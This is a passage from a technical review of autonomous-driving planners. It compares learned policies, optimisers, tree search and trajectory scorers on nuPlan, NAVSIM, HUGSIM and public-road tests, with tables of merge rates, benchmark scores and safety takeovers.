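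The table shows the results of 1,200 test runs. Each cell lists the percentages of successful merges, collisions and timeouts, in that order.

| Other drivers | Optimiser alone | Policy alone | Policy and optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative | 78 / 11 / 10 | 86 / 3 / 11 | 86 / 0 / 14 |
| Mixed | 62 / 22 / 16 | 69 / 2 / 29 | 70 / 0 / 30 |
| Mostly uncooperative | 26 / 57 / 19 | 31 / 5 / 64 | 36 / 0 / 64 |

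Combining the policy with the optimiser eliminated collisions, but it got the car through more often than the policy alone only among uncooperative drivers. In Brito and colleagues' table, the combined method times out at least as often as each component in every setting, although they conclude that it has fewer deadlocks than either. Some timeouts were probably unavoidable, since among uncooperative drivers the car often has to wait for a gap that may not come in time.

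The results of the optimiser alone depend heavily on tuning. In Achin Agarwal's master's thesis, *Safe Navigation in Dense Traffic Scenarios using Reinforcement Learning as Global Guidance* (2020), an earlier version of the work, the optimiser had a target speed of 3 metres per second and merged in only 38% of runs among mixed drivers, against 81% for the combination. In the later paper, the optimiser had a fixed target speed of 2 metres per second, and the combination's lead shrank from 43 points to 8. The combination's own success rate also fell, to 70%, so the optimiser's tuning was not the only thing that changed.

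Still, the policy seems to pick suitable gaps. In 600 further runs among a mix of drivers, it merged mostly in front of cooperative ones, although it cannot directly observe which drivers are cooperative. In one run, the car edged towards the main lane to see whether a driver would yield, and stopped when the driver did not. It tried the same with a second driver, who did not yield either, and merged when a third made room.

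How long the policy must hold each speed during training also matters. Among uncooperative drivers, a policy trained to choose a new speed every 0.2 seconds merged in 37% of runs, while one trained to choose every 0.4 seconds never merged. Brito and colleagues explain that holding a high speed for longer near the merging point often leads to a crash, so the policy learned to prefer low speeds. This resembles the training optimum in which Roach stood still, and an optimiser that follows the policy's speed has the same problem.

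### Fitting blocks to a road

A more direct comparison of policy, optimiser and combination comes from the University of Michigan and the Toyota Research Institute. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Envelope MPC*, describe a planner for driving at the limits of tyre grip. It does not follow a prescribed line but may use the whole drivable area, which it represents as a chain of overlapping blocks. Fewer blocks make the driving optimisation faster, so each block should be as large as possible. The planner designs them one at a time:

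1. A policy trained with PPO looks at the road edges and proposes the position, angle, length and width of a block. In training, its reward was the block's area inside the road minus its area outside, multiplied by its length.
2. The planner shrinks the proposed length and width to 80%, so that the optimiser is likely to start from a block that fits.
3. The optimiser enlarges the block as far as the road edges allow.
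4. The next stretch of road starts at the centre of the finished block.

The optimiser can get trapped here too. At a sharp bend, for example, a long block can lie along the road either before or after the bend. The block would have to shrink before it could turn from one position to the other, and the optimiser avoids shrinking it because the goal is a larger area.

The Michigan team compared three versions on an emergency lane change and on a race track. The policy alone was fastest, but its blocks were sometimes suboptimal and could extend beyond the road. The optimiser alone produced near-optimal blocks within the road, but it was the slowest and prone to local optima. Starting the optimiser from the policy's block made local optima less likely, kept the blocks within the road and took less time than the optimiser alone.

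This is the hoped-for pattern, but the team shows the difference in quality with pictures of two roads and does not count how often each version got trapped. The task is also easier than merging. Road edges do not move, and a poor block only leaves the car with less room, whereas a car that chooses the wrong gap may never merge.

A learned starting point may also be unnecessary where the optimiser has few distinct options. *Reference-Free, Long-Horizon Trajectory Optimization for Aggressive Autonomous Driving in Milliseconds* (2026) always starts from the same guess, driving straight ahead with almost no wheel slip, which the planner computes once per vehicle. The paper argues that optimising a full, drivable trajectory as the guess would be about as hard as the main problem. A fixed guess may be enough to start the optimiser on an empty race track, but it does not indicate which gap to take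 in traffic.

### Undoing a wrong choice

If the policy picks the wrong family, refinement makes the trajectory smoother and safer but normally leaves it in that family. In one run reported by Brito and colleagues, the policy misjudged an uncooperative driver and started to merge in front of that car at 12.1 seconds. The collision constraints made the optimiser abort, and by 15.5 seconds the car was steering away. It merged in front of a different, cooperative driver at about 22 seconds. The optimiser prevented a crash, but the car got through only because the moving traffic gave it a new opportunity, which a stationary obstacle would not have done.

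To correct the choice itself, the planner needs at least one starting trajectory from another family. De Groot and colleagues' planner, T-MPC, finds several by sampling. It builds a sparse graph of collision-free connections through space and time, removes paths that belong to a family it has already found, and gives each remaining path to a separate optimiser. The optimisers run in parallel, and the robot follows the feasible result with the lowest cost. A numerical optimiser moves in finite steps and may jump across an obstacle into another family, so T-MPC adds constraints that hold each optimiser in its own. It leaves the cost function unchanged, so the results remain comparable. In the merging example, it would compare costs of 25 and 121 and merge ahead.

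De Groot and colleagues tested T-MPC on a mobile robot among pedestrians, where it found faster trajectories than existing planners. T-MPC relies on predictions of where the pedestrians will go, made before the robot chooses its path. In dense traffic, such predictions could rule out merging ahead of another car, because the gap opens only once the merging car starts to move over. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) instead predict the other drivers' reactions separately for each action the car is considering. In simulation, this method was safer and more efficient than predicting first and planning afterwards.

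A learned policy could also propose several candidates instead of one. *End-to-End Learning of Behavioural Inputs for Autonomous Driving in Dense Traffic* (Shrestha, Idoko and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to suggest a range of lane offsets and speeds, from which the planner draws samples for its optimiser. The training uses the optimiser's results, so the network learns suggestions that help the optimiser converge. The learned suggestions led to substantially fewer collisions than hand-designed ones. *Integrated Decision and Control* (2021) uses the critic from reinforcement learning to choose among candidate paths and the actor to follow the chosen one.

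As with repeated parking attempts, drawing several candidates from one policy helps only if the policy sometimes picks the right family of solutions. The fallback policies of Lecerf and colleagues would provide different families more reliably, because they were trained with a penalty for repeating each other's paths.

To tell which candidate is better, the planner, like a broader search, also needs a horizon or value estimate that covers the benefit of waiting. It should not switch families over a tiny difference in cost. T-MPC makes more consistent choices by recognising its earlier trajectories from one cycle to the next.

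## How much does search add to a policy that already drives well?

Search can improve a weak policy the most. The highway network that missed 86 exits out of 100 on its own missed none with tree search. The strongest driving policies of 2026 complete almost every scenario in the usual tests without search, so search can add little to their average scores. How a policy handles dead ends also has little effect on those averages, because only a few of the scenarios contain one.

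### DriveRL without search

*DriveZero* contains the cleanest comparison, because the Xiaomi team tested one trained policy with and without search and changed nothing else. The policy, DriveRL, receives exact data on the last 0.8 seconds of movement of up to 95 other road users, the nearby lanes and traffic lights, and two points ahead on its route. It outputs a probability distribution over two commands, jerk and steering rate. A second planner, also called DriveZero, learned to reproduce DriveRL's trajectories from camera images and does not use this search.

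The team trained DriveRL with PPO from random weights, without any human driving to imitate. Recordings supplied only the starting scenes and the goals. In half of the simulated worlds the other vehicles replayed their recorded tracks, and in the other half they reacted under the IDM formula. Training took about 21 hours and covered some 52 billion steps of 0.2 seconds each, or about 330 years of driving. The reward at each step is:

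r = h + (1 − d) · (g + (1/110) · ∏ q_k)

- h is the penalty for a serious event, −1 for a collision and about −2 for leaving the road.
- d is 1 if such an event has just ended the run, and 0 otherwise.
- g is a single bonus of 0.5 when the car first comes within 1.5 metres of its goal.
- The six factors q_k, each between 0 and 1, measure lane crossing, distance from the centre line, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and respect for the speed limit.

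Because the reward multiplies the six factors, a smooth ride cannot make up for driving too close to another car. Only the goal bonus rewards progress, so a car that stops in the middle of its lane can still score well on all six.

### How the search chooses an action

Without search, DriveRL carries out its most probable action. With search, it does the following at each planning step:

1. Keep the most probable action as the default, and draw up to 63 alternatives at random from the policy's distribution.
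2. Simulate each of these for five steps. The candidate is only the first action. For the other four steps, the simulation uses the policy's most probable action in whatever situation has arisen. Other road users keep their current acceleration and rate of turn.
3. Give each candidate the score S = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V, where γ is 0.99 and V is the critic's estimate of the state value after the fifth step. If the simulated car crashes, everything after the crash counts as zero.
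4. Carry out the best alternative only if its score beats the default's by more than 0.03. Otherwise, carry out the default.

The car switches from its default plan only if an alternative scores better by a margin of 0.03. A perfect step earns 1/110, so five perfect steps, or one second of driving, earn about 0.045. An alternative that only improves the ride during that second passes the margin only if the default loses at least two thirds of the available reward. Avoiding a predicted collision passes easily, because a collision loses 1 point and all later reward. Otherwise, the critic's value for the resulting situation has to be at least 0.032 higher. For example, if the value is 0.70 after the default, the car switches to an alternative with a value of 0.74 but not to one with 0.72.

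The search is also very local, because each alternative differs from the policy for only one step of 0.2 seconds. In that step, the hardest braking command changes the acceleration by at most 1.6 metres per second squared. This is one-step lookahead with a short rollout. It can brake slightly earlier than the policy would, but it cannot plan two unusual moves in a row. It could leave a dead end that requires several such moves only if the critic already gave the first intermediate pose a higher value.

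### Results on six nuPlan tests

The team used three sets of 15-second scenarios: Val14 (1,118 scenarios), Test14-hard (272) and Test14-random (261). They ran each set with non-reactive traffic (NR) and with reactive traffic (R). Each numbered column gives the scores when the search compares that many first actions.

| Test | No search | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 NR | 95.16 | 95.17 | 95.22 | 95.49 | 95.54 |
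| Val14 R | 94.25 | 94.49 | 94.38 | 94.43 | 94.53 |
| Hard NR | 89.97 | 89.97 | 89.98 | 90.95 | 91.13 |
| Hard R | 89.18 | 89.05 | 88.97 | 88.85 | 89.15 |
| Random NR | 94.50 | 94.92 | 95.29 | 95.83 | 95.93 |
| Random R | 95.00 | 95.11 | 94.98 | 94.84 | 95.12 |
| Mean | 93.01 | 93.12 | 93.13 | 93.40 | 93.57 |

With 64 candidates, search raised the mean by 0.56 points, which is 8% of the points the policy had been losing. Most of the gain came from the larger budgets, which fits how the search draws candidates. If the policy gives a useful group of actions a total probability of 1%, seven random draws include at least one of them 7% of the time, and 63 draws do so 47% of the time. The mean was still rising at 64 candidates, so a larger budget might add more.

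The gain also depended on the traffic. Averaged over the three sets, it was 0.99 points with non-reactive traffic and 0.12 with reactive traffic. Search improved the score on every test except the hard set with reactive traffic, where the score was slightly lower at every budget. Part of the reason is probably that the search assumes other cars don't react to DriveRL, which is true of replayed traffic but not of cars that brake when DriveRL moves in front of them.

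These differences are small for tests of this size. The largest, 1.43 points on 261 scenarios, equals the gain from turning fewer than four complete failures into perfect runs. When the team changed the route points it gave to the same policy, without any search, the hard non-reactive score rose from 89.97 to 90.74, while the mean over all six tests barely changed. A shift of 0.8 on one of the smaller tests may therefore mean little. The evidence is stronger on Val14, the largest set, where search scored higher than the policy alone at every budget and with both kinds of traffic.

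### Which failures did search repair?

*DriveZero* breaks the scores down by type of failure only for DriveRL, the policy without search, so we cannot tell which failures search removed. The breakdown does show which failures there were to remove. One component checks whether the car makes progress at all, and the percentages imply that DriveRL failed this check in 41 of 3,302 runs, or 1.2%. The failure rate was highest on the hard set with reactive traffic, at nine of 272 runs, and search did not help there. The collision score of 97.4 in the same test corresponds to about seven lost runs, so stalling was at least as common as crashing.

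This is weak evidence that the search does not get a stalled car moving. The simulation lasts one second, which is short for this purpose, and its reward does not count progress. Some of the nine cars may also have had no clear path, since *CaRL* notes that IDM vehicles sometimes block the road in nuPlan's reactive tests.

Search also ignores whatever the reward leaves out. Neither DriveRL's reward nor the nuPlan score penalizes running a red light, so a search that uses DriveRL's reward doesn't either. When the Xiaomi team added a penalty in a smaller training run, red-light violations in scenes where the human driver had complied fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six test scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. Each of these drops is at least twice the mean gain from searching.

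### Simulating and scoring without a learned policy

A planner can also compare simulated drives without any trained network. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) introduced PDM-Closed, which works as follows:

1. Choose a lane centre line to follow, and forecast how the other road users will move.
2. Use the IDM formula to plan a drive along the line at each of five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit.
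3. Simulate each plan, including how the car's controller would follow it.
4. Score the simulated drives and follow the best.

The same paper describes PDM-Hybrid, in which a network corrects only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller uses just the first two seconds, so the learned part has little influence on the driving.

PDM-Closed allows a comparison of three kinds of driver on Val14. The table combines scores from *DriveZero* and *CaRL*. PLUTO is a network that learned from human driving. It proposes several trajectories, which developers can combine with PDM-Closed's scoring. *DriveZero* lists lower scores for PLUTO than *CaRL* does, probably because they are for the network without that scoring. In each cell, the first figure is for non-reactive traffic and the second is for reactive traffic.

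| Driver | How it learned | Alone | With simulation and scoring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (PDM-Closed with scoring) | Hand-written rule | 75.6 / 77.3 | 92.8 / 92.1 | 17.2 / 14.8 |
| PLUTO | Imitation | 89.0 / 80.0 | 92.6 / 89.7 | 3.6 / 9.7 |
| DriveRL | Reinforcement learning | 95.2 / 94.3 | 95.5 / 94.5 | 0.4 / 0.3 |

Search adds less as the driver improves, even as a share of the points left to win. With non-reactive traffic, simulation and scoring recovered 71% of the points that IDM had lost, 32% of PLUTO's and 8% of DriveRL's. One possible explanation is that the failures that remain after heavy training are harder to repair. Another is that DriveRL's search is the most local of the three, whereas PDM-Closed compares whole drives at very different speeds. These results cannot separate the two explanations.

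CaRL drives without search and was trained by reinforcement learning with a simple reward for route completion. Its scores of 91.3 and 90.6 are close to PDM-Closed's, and in the Tübingen team's tests it took 14 milliseconds per step, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed collided slightly less often, but CaRL completed more of its routes. CaRL had particular trouble with pedestrians. A later version with more training scored 93.9 and 93.1, so a policy without search has now overtaken PDM-Closed on this benchmark.

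Val14 consists mostly of ordinary driving. *interPlan*, the benchmark in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), collects rarer situations, such as jaywalking pedestrians and parked cars that block the lane. PDM-Closed scored 92 on Val14 but 42 on interPlan, which was still the best result there. In ten scenarios with a parked car to overtake, it got past only in the easiest, which had no oncoming traffic. PDM-Closed compares five speeds along a lane, which does not help much when the car has to leave the lane. With jaywalkers, it did worse than the plain IDM formula that generates its plans, and the paper points out that PDM-Closed judges speeds by looking only two seconds ahead.

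### Searching around a planned trajectory

Many camera-based planners already contain half of a search. They generate a set of candidate trajectories, a learned *scorer* estimates the quality of each, and the car follows the best. If every candidate is poor, the car follows a poor one. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, therefore use the scorer to look for new trajectories. Their method, TOAD, needs no further training:

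1. Convert the planner's chosen trajectory into a sequence of accelerations and turning rates.
2. Draw 64 variations from a bell-shaped distribution around it. The distribution is wide where the planner's own candidates disagreed and narrow where they agreed.
3. Turn each variation back into a trajectory and compute its score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original and another for discomfort.
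4. Centre a new distribution on the eight best variations, and return to step 2. Five rounds are usual, and 100 for planners that choose from a very large fixed set of trajectories.
5. Compare the final result with the planner's original choice, and follow whichever has the higher score.

This procedure is called the cross-entropy method. Xu and colleagues applied it to seven planners. Six learned largely from human driving. The seventh, ZTRS, learned from rule-based rewards without human demonstrations, which makes it the closest of the seven to a reinforcement-learned policy. TOAD used the scorer from the planner DrivoR for all seven.

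The main benchmark, NAVSIM, shows the planner a recorded scene and simulates the single four-second trajectory it returns. Version 2 adds a second stage with scenes that start near where the first plan might end. On version 2, search raised the score of DrivoR, the strongest planner, from 54.6 to 56.3 out of 100, and that of iPad, the weakest, from 34.7 to 49.8. On version 1, where scores are already high, DrivoR gained 0.1 points and iPad gained 1.7.

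Much of iPad's gain came from using DrivoR's better scorer. Choosing again among iPad's original candidates with that scorer gave a score of 45.6, and search added the last 4.2 points. For the planner Hydra-MDP, the same change of scorer lowered the score from 40.9 to 37.3, and only searching for new trajectories raised it, to 49.7. Smoothing the chosen trajectory made little difference to iPad and hurt Hydra-MDP, so smoother driving does not explain the gains.

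Neither version of NAVSIM is a good test of whether a car gets stuck. Under the version 1 formula, a plan that makes no progress but stays safe and comfortable still scores 7/12 of the maximum, or 58 out of 100. HUGSIM, a closed-loop test in 3D reconstructions of real streets, multiplies driving quality by the share of the route completed, so a stuck car loses most of its score. Adding TOAD to DrivoR made the car drive more safely and raised the mean HUGSIM score from 35.7 to 38.3, but the share of the route completed fell from 49.8% to 48.5%. Xu and colleagues also report that TOAD does worse than the planner alone in some situations, including dense, slow traffic, where it gives up progress.

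### How search exploits errors in a scorer

Step 5 guarantees that the scorer's estimate for the final trajectory is never lower than for the original, apart from the penalty for discomfort. On the benchmark itself, TOAD's trajectory was still worse than the planner's in 18 to 28% of scenarios on version 1 and in 21 to 35% on version 2, though most of these losses were small.

Searching more candidates can lead a car to choose a worse trajectory. Suppose, as an invented example, that the planner's own trajectory is worth 90 and the scorer rates it correctly. The search also considers trajectories unlike any in the scorer's training data. They are worth only 70, and the scorer's errors on them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Any one of them has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 90. The chance that at least one does is 17% with eight independent candidates and 77% with 64,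 and when this happens the car loses 20 points. The search can select the scorer's errors without targeting them, because it picks the highest score from a large set.

Xu and colleagues replaced DrivoR's scorer with one from another planner, GTRS-A, that had learned to rate a fixed list of trajectories. The result fell from 54.6 to 38.2 when the new scorer chose among DrivoR's existing candidates, and to 24.7 when it guided a search. They suggest that DrivoR's own scorer stays reliable away from the original candidates because it learned from freely generated trajectories. Even so, their results with iPad were best after five rounds of search and fell with more.

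A switching rule limits the damage by making it harder to leave the original plan. In the example, requiring a lead of 5 points reduces the chance of a bad switch among 64 candidates from 77% to 33%, but the planner also ignores every real improvement smaller than 5 points. DriveRL uses a margin of 0.03 in this way. Adding a second scorer also helps. If the two scorers make independent errors of the same size, the chance that both score the same bad candidate above the original plan is 3%. Scorers trained on similar data will share some errors, so the real protection is weaker.

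For the unsuitable scorers, Xu and colleagues added a rule that stops the search early when the scorer's confidence falls and lets the car switch to a new trajectory only if the planner's own scorer also prefers it. With the GTRS-A scorer, the rule raised the result from 24.7 to 54.2, slightly below the 54.6 of the planner alone. It prevented nearly all of the harm, but the search still did not improve on the planner.

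### Two scorers that must agree

*DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the downsides of such a rule. Its planner starts from the output of ChainFlow, a planner that learns from human trajectories, and searches first over the trajectory's end points and then over its shape and timing. The version of ChainFlow used is called DiffGRPO, after a reinforcement-learning method, so it was probably also trained with reinforcement learning. The scorers of ChainFlow and DrivoR both evaluate the later changes, and the final stages accept a change only when both predict a gain.

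The task leaves little room for error. In one scene, two requested end points 5 centimetres apart produced trajectories that scored 100 and 0. A search can find a safe region this narrow, but a slightly inaccurate scorer can send the car outside it.

Rao and colleagues also added 960 trajectories to each of six planners' candidate sets. The best available trajectory improved by 0.2 to 1.5 points, but the one a single scorer picked got worse by 1.5 to 1.9 points. Requiring two scorers to agree improved results by 1.5 to 2.3 points over a single scorer, roughly making up for that loss.

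The main test used 12,146 scenes from NAVSIM version 1. The planner alone scored zero in 198 of them, usually because it collided or left the road. The table shows how different searches affected these failures. A large loss is a drop of more than 20 points in a scene.

| Method in *DriveTTO* | Mean score | Failures repaired | New failures | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 94.88 | – | – | – |
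| Cross-entropy search | 95.10 | 17 | 1 | 11 |
| Full method | 95.51 | 102 | 41 | 118 |
| Full method with an extra early check | 95.39 | 52 | 16 | 52 |
| Full method with a check at the end only | 95.06 | 11 | 3 | 21 |

The full method repaired 51% of the failures, far more than the results above would suggest for a strong planner. It also created two new failures for every five it repaired, even though both scorers had to agree on the final changes. Adding an early check cut the large losses by more than half, but it also cut the repairs by nearly half. The mean score rose by only 0.63 points because the 198 failures made up only 1.6% of the scenes. A small gain in the average score can therefore include both a useful repair rate and a serious number of new mistakes.

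The true gain may be smaller, since Rao and colleagues chose some settings using the same scenes they tested on. On eight scenes from version 2, their search lowered the score from 61.6 to 57.9 and TOAD lowered it to 56.5, although eight scenes are too few to prove much.

### Refinement on the hardest drives

The same research group's DriveSTA searches during training instead of on the road. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) altered each recorded human trajectory in thousands of ways and simulated the results, which produced 2.6 million good alternatives. The planner learned from these examples and their scores, without reinforcement learning. On the road, it proposes 64 trajectories, adjusts each with a diffusion model in 12 steps, and picks one with a learned scorer. Like the parking planner DRIP, it corrects its proposals without simulating what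 would follow. It faces the same risk as TOAD because its scorer still has to judge new trajectories.

The HUGSIM scores below compare the planner before and after Rao and colleagues added refinement, with two amounts of training data:

| DriveSTA version | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103,000 scenes, no refinement | 73.8 | 41.0 | 20.7 | 25.7 | 36.9 |
| 103,000 scenes, refinement | 75.9 | 58.6 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 44.0 |
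| 233,000 scenes, no refinement | 74.0 | 56.8 | 21.4 | 30.3 | 44.0 |
| 233,000 scenes, refinement | 75.2 | 61.5 | 27.6 | 27.3 | 46.7 |

In both cases, refinement raised the mean but lowered the score on the 84 extreme episodes. The car also completed less of its route in those episodes, 39.5% instead of 41.2% with the smaller training set and 40.6% instead of 44.6% with the larger one. The 0.4-point drop in score is negligible, but the 3.0-point drop might not be. Refinement may not be the sole cause, because the refined versions also had an extra stage of training and each was trained only once.

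Two of Rao and colleagues' other findings suggest an explanation. The alternatives used in training were all altered versions of what a human did, so they included few entirely different manoeuvres, which the hardest episodes may require. The scorers were also specialised. The scorer from before refinement chose better among the initial proposals (an average of 94.4 against 93.9), while the scorer trained with refinement chose better among refined trajectories (94.7 against 93.5). If a change in the kind of trajectory makes a scorer less accurate on ordinary scenes, the scorer is likely to be even less reliable in extreme ones, where the policy most needs a good alternative.

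## Can a real car afford the search?

Traffic keeps moving while a car's planner computes, whereas a simulator can pause. Motional, a company that develops driverless cars, wanted a new plan at least every 100 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.4 metres. When the company used a learned policy everywhere it could in its tree search, each plan took 912 milliseconds, in which the car would travel almost 13 metres. Without the policy in the tree, the same search took 10 milliseconds.

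### 100 milliseconds on one thread

In September 2025, Motional announced *TreeIRL*, to its knowledge the first planner based on Monte Carlo tree search to drive on public roads. The search controls only the car's speed along the centre of its lane. It looks eight seconds ahead and, for every half second of simulated time, picks one of five values of jerk from −2 to 2 metres per second cubed. Those 16 choices allow about 150 billion possible sequences. The team found that driving stopped improving at around 400 search iterations.

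The learned policy is a small network that the team trained with PPO for 40 million steps in a car-following simulator. It could help the search in three places. It could supply the prior, and it could drive the rollouts that judge each new situation (or its critic could estimate the value directly). It could also do the *padding*, which extends the 100 trajectories that the search puts forward to the full eight seconds. Without the policy, the search gives all five actions the same prior and uses the car-following formula IDM for the rest. The team timed the combinations on a laptop, limited to one processor thread as on the car:

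| Prior | Judging new situations | Padding | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy rollouts | Policy | 912 ms |
| Equal | Policy rollouts | IDM | 569 ms |
| Policy | Critic | Policy | 256 ms |
| Equal | IDM rollouts | Policy | 151 ms |
| Equal | Critic | IDM | 49 ms |
| Policy | IDM rollouts | IDM | 46 ms |
| Equal | IDM rollouts | IDM | 10 ms |
| No search, policy alone | – | – | 2.2 ms |

The last row covers one eight-second drive under the policy, which takes 16 network calls, so each call takes about 0.14 milliseconds. One iteration of the search with IDM takes about 0.025 milliseconds. A network call therefore takes as long as five or six iterations, and is worth making only if it saves more than that. Policy rollouts need around ten calls per iteration, which explains why they add more than half a second.

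### Why the learned policy made the search timid

The time limit ruled out policy rollouts and policy padding, but not the policy prior, since that version took 46 milliseconds. The team also dropped the policy because the car had fewer collisions but made less progress when the policy served as the prior or rollout driver.

The policy was cautious because its input describes only the car itself, the vehicle directly ahead, the speed limit and the next stopping point, and leaves out vehicles in neighbouring lanes. In training, cars sometimes cut in suddenly, and the policy had no way to anticipate them. Suppose that a car cuts in on 5% of stretches, that the penalty for a crash is 100 points, and that the penalty for hanging back is 1 point. Without information about the neighbouring lanes, the expected penalty for keeping speed is 5 points on every stretch, so the policy always hangs back.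 The search uses forecasts of where the other vehicles will go. If the forecast puts the risk on a particular stretch at 0.1%, the expected penalty for keeping speed there is only 0.1 points, and the car can drive on.

Without the policy, using equal priors, the car made more progress but collided more often. This result may not apply to every learned prior. A policy that received the neighbouring vehicles as input might have made the search less cautious, although it would probably need a larger and slower network.

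### A hundred candidates and a judge

The final design uses learning before and after the search, but not inside it:

1. A prediction network forecasts the movements of the other vehicles. The search uses only the likeliest forecast for each and assumes that nobody reacts to the car, which saves time.
2. The search runs 400 iterations with equal priors and IDM rollouts.
3. Starting from the present situation, the planner walks through the finished tree, taking the most visited branches first, and collects the first 100 end points. IDM extends each to eight seconds.
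4. A second network, the scorer, rates how human each of the 100 trajectories looks, and the car follows the best.

The team trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of expert driving by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward people seem to be pursuing from their behaviour. In each recorded scene, the scorer had to pick the candidate closest to what the human did.

This division of labour reduces the work of the search, which only has to find a sensible kind of behaviour, such as slowing down, rather than the single best trajectory. The scorer then chooses between braking gently and braking abruptly. It runs once per plan, whereas a learned policy inside the tree runs hundreds or thousands of times.

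Software that runs after the search can also use up the time that a fast search saves. Motional tried two versions of the last step, which turns the chosen trajectory into one the car can physically follow. A full optimiser took 73 milliseconds on average and up to 247, while a light smoother took 15 on average and at most 26. On the road, the search-only planner tapped the brakes sharply every 0.6 miles with the optimiser and every 1.5 miles with the smoother.

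The team suspects that the search was working from a wrong estimate of the car's motion. Each new plan is computed as if the car had already carried out the last command. While the optimiser was still working on the first gentle braking command, the search ran several more times and added more braking each time. By the time the optimiser caught up, the plan had become a hard stop.

### Las Vegas

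The team compared TreeIRL with three of its own alternatives. The first is the tree search without the scorer. The second is DriveIRL, an earlier Motional planner that uses the same kind of scorer but takes its candidates from a simple generator that produces the same spread of speeds in every scene. The third, DriveIRL-Safe, adds a rule to DriveIRL that removes candidates likely to cause a collision.

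All four planners had at-fault collisions in about 1% of 7,051 nuPlan scenarios from Las Vegas with replayed traffic, so the test was too easy to separate them on safety. The team then selected 134 scenarios in which another car cuts in at short distance, and later tested all four planners on public roads in Las Vegas with a safety driver on board. The takeover and slow-driving counts below are calculated from the team's published miles per event.

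| | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in hard cut-ins | 31% | 34% | 16% | 19% |
| Comfortable drives in hard cut-ins | 84% | 86% | 75% | 87% |
| Autonomous miles on the road | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Reports of driving too slowly | 0 | 11 | 31 | 2 |

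In the simulated cut-ins, a plain safety rule prevented slightly more collisions than the search, but it made the ride less comfortable. On the road, the rule also made the car drive slowly. When the rule removes dangerous maneuvers from a fixed set of candidates, only harsh braking may remain. A tree search generates its candidates for the scene in front of the car, so more of them are usable.

TreeIRL is probably better than the search alone, but how much better is uncertain because fifteen takeovers is a small sample. If takeovers occur at random, the true rate could be anywhere from one every 11 miles to one every 32 for TreeIRL, and from one every 5 to one every 14 for the search alone. The two were much closer in Motional's most detailed simulator, with front collisions in 3% and 4% of runs.

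Part of the difference may come from how the team counted takeovers. Safety drivers take over when the car seems unsafe, but when the team replayed these moments in simulation, a substantial number did not end in a collision without the takeover. Measurements that don't rely on judgement showed smaller gaps. For example, TreeIRL tapped the brakes sharply every 1.11 miles and the search alone every 1.08. Motional also ran the tests itself, on similar but not identical drives.

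None of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers was for a cut-in or for following the car ahead too closely. Four were at traffic lights, and the other 11 fall outside the published categories. Even one takeover every 18 miles is far too many for a car without a safety driver.

The more serious limit for a car that gets stuck is that *TreeIRL* cannot steer around anything. It chooses only the car's speed, so it cannot get past a double-parked van that blocks its lane, however long it searches. Adding three sideways options to each of the five speed choices would multiply the number of 16-step sequences by 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. The team expects that a search guided by a simple rule like IDM would then need too many iterations, and suggests using a policy trained like Gigaflow as the guide instead. Adding the manoeuvres that would free a stuck car may therefore bring back the network calls that the team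 removed partly to save time.

### Other planners on the road

Other companies have put forms of run-time comparison that need less computation on public roads. May Mobility gives its cars a set of complete driving strategies. The car simulates what would happen under each, including how other road users might respond, and follows the one with the best outcome. Because it compares whole strategies instead of building a tree of small actions, a handful of simulations can cover a long manoeuvre. The company's founder, Edwin Olson, told the University of Michigan that the on-board simulator runs about 30,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, the car could simulate 300 ten-second drives in a tenth of a second.

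In 2026 May Mobility launched a version in which learned strategies compete with established ones, according to its press release in mmminimal's *May Mobility launches New AV Architecture That Understands and Reasons*. EVMagz reports that the company has completed more than 525,000 commercial rides and 1.1 million autonomous miles, with driverless service in three US states. This is much more driving than Motional reported, but the totals do not show how much the simulations contributed compared with the rest of the car.

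A reporter from Tech Brew (2025) rode in one of these cars in Ann Arbor with no safety driver. The car stopped in a car park behind a garbage truck that had not yet begun to empty a dumpster, and waited until the truck had finished and moved away. A human might have driven around it. Olson defended the car's decision as safe, if not perfect. A planner that compares strategies can still choose to wait, either because no strategy on its list goes around the obstacle or because waiting scores better.

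The delivery company Meituan relies more on learning. *DriveAnchor* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that proposes trajectories and a selector that rejects unsafe ones and ranks the rest. In a demonstration on urban roads, the network proposed six candidates. It runs in about 2 milliseconds on Nvidia's Orin chip for cars because it corrects whole trajectories in four passes and never builds a tree. The production version switches to a rule-based planner if every candidate fails the checks, but the demonstration version had no such fallback.

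### Fewer and cheaper network calls

Tree search reaches new situations one at a time, which is an inefficient way to use a neural network. For highways without lanes, Peridis and colleagues compute the priors for the top of the tree before the search starts. With 15 actions per step, the first three levels contain 1 + 15 + 225 = 241 situations. A graphics processor evaluates all of them together in 44 milliseconds, compared with 26 milliseconds for a single one. A fourth level would raise the total to 3,616 situations and the time to 182 milliseconds.

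Whether guidance saves time depends on how long each search iteration takes. In the densest traffic that Peridis and colleagues tested, guidance saved up to 300 iterations. At the speed of Motional's search, 300 iterations take about 8 milliseconds, while computing the priors takes 44. Guidance would save time only if each iteration took longer than about 0.15 milliseconds. Much of the 44 milliseconds is spent passing data between two programming languages, and Peridis and colleagues expect a version in one language to be much faster. The method also requires the planner to list future situations in advance, which theirs can do because they assume that neighbouring cars hold their speed.

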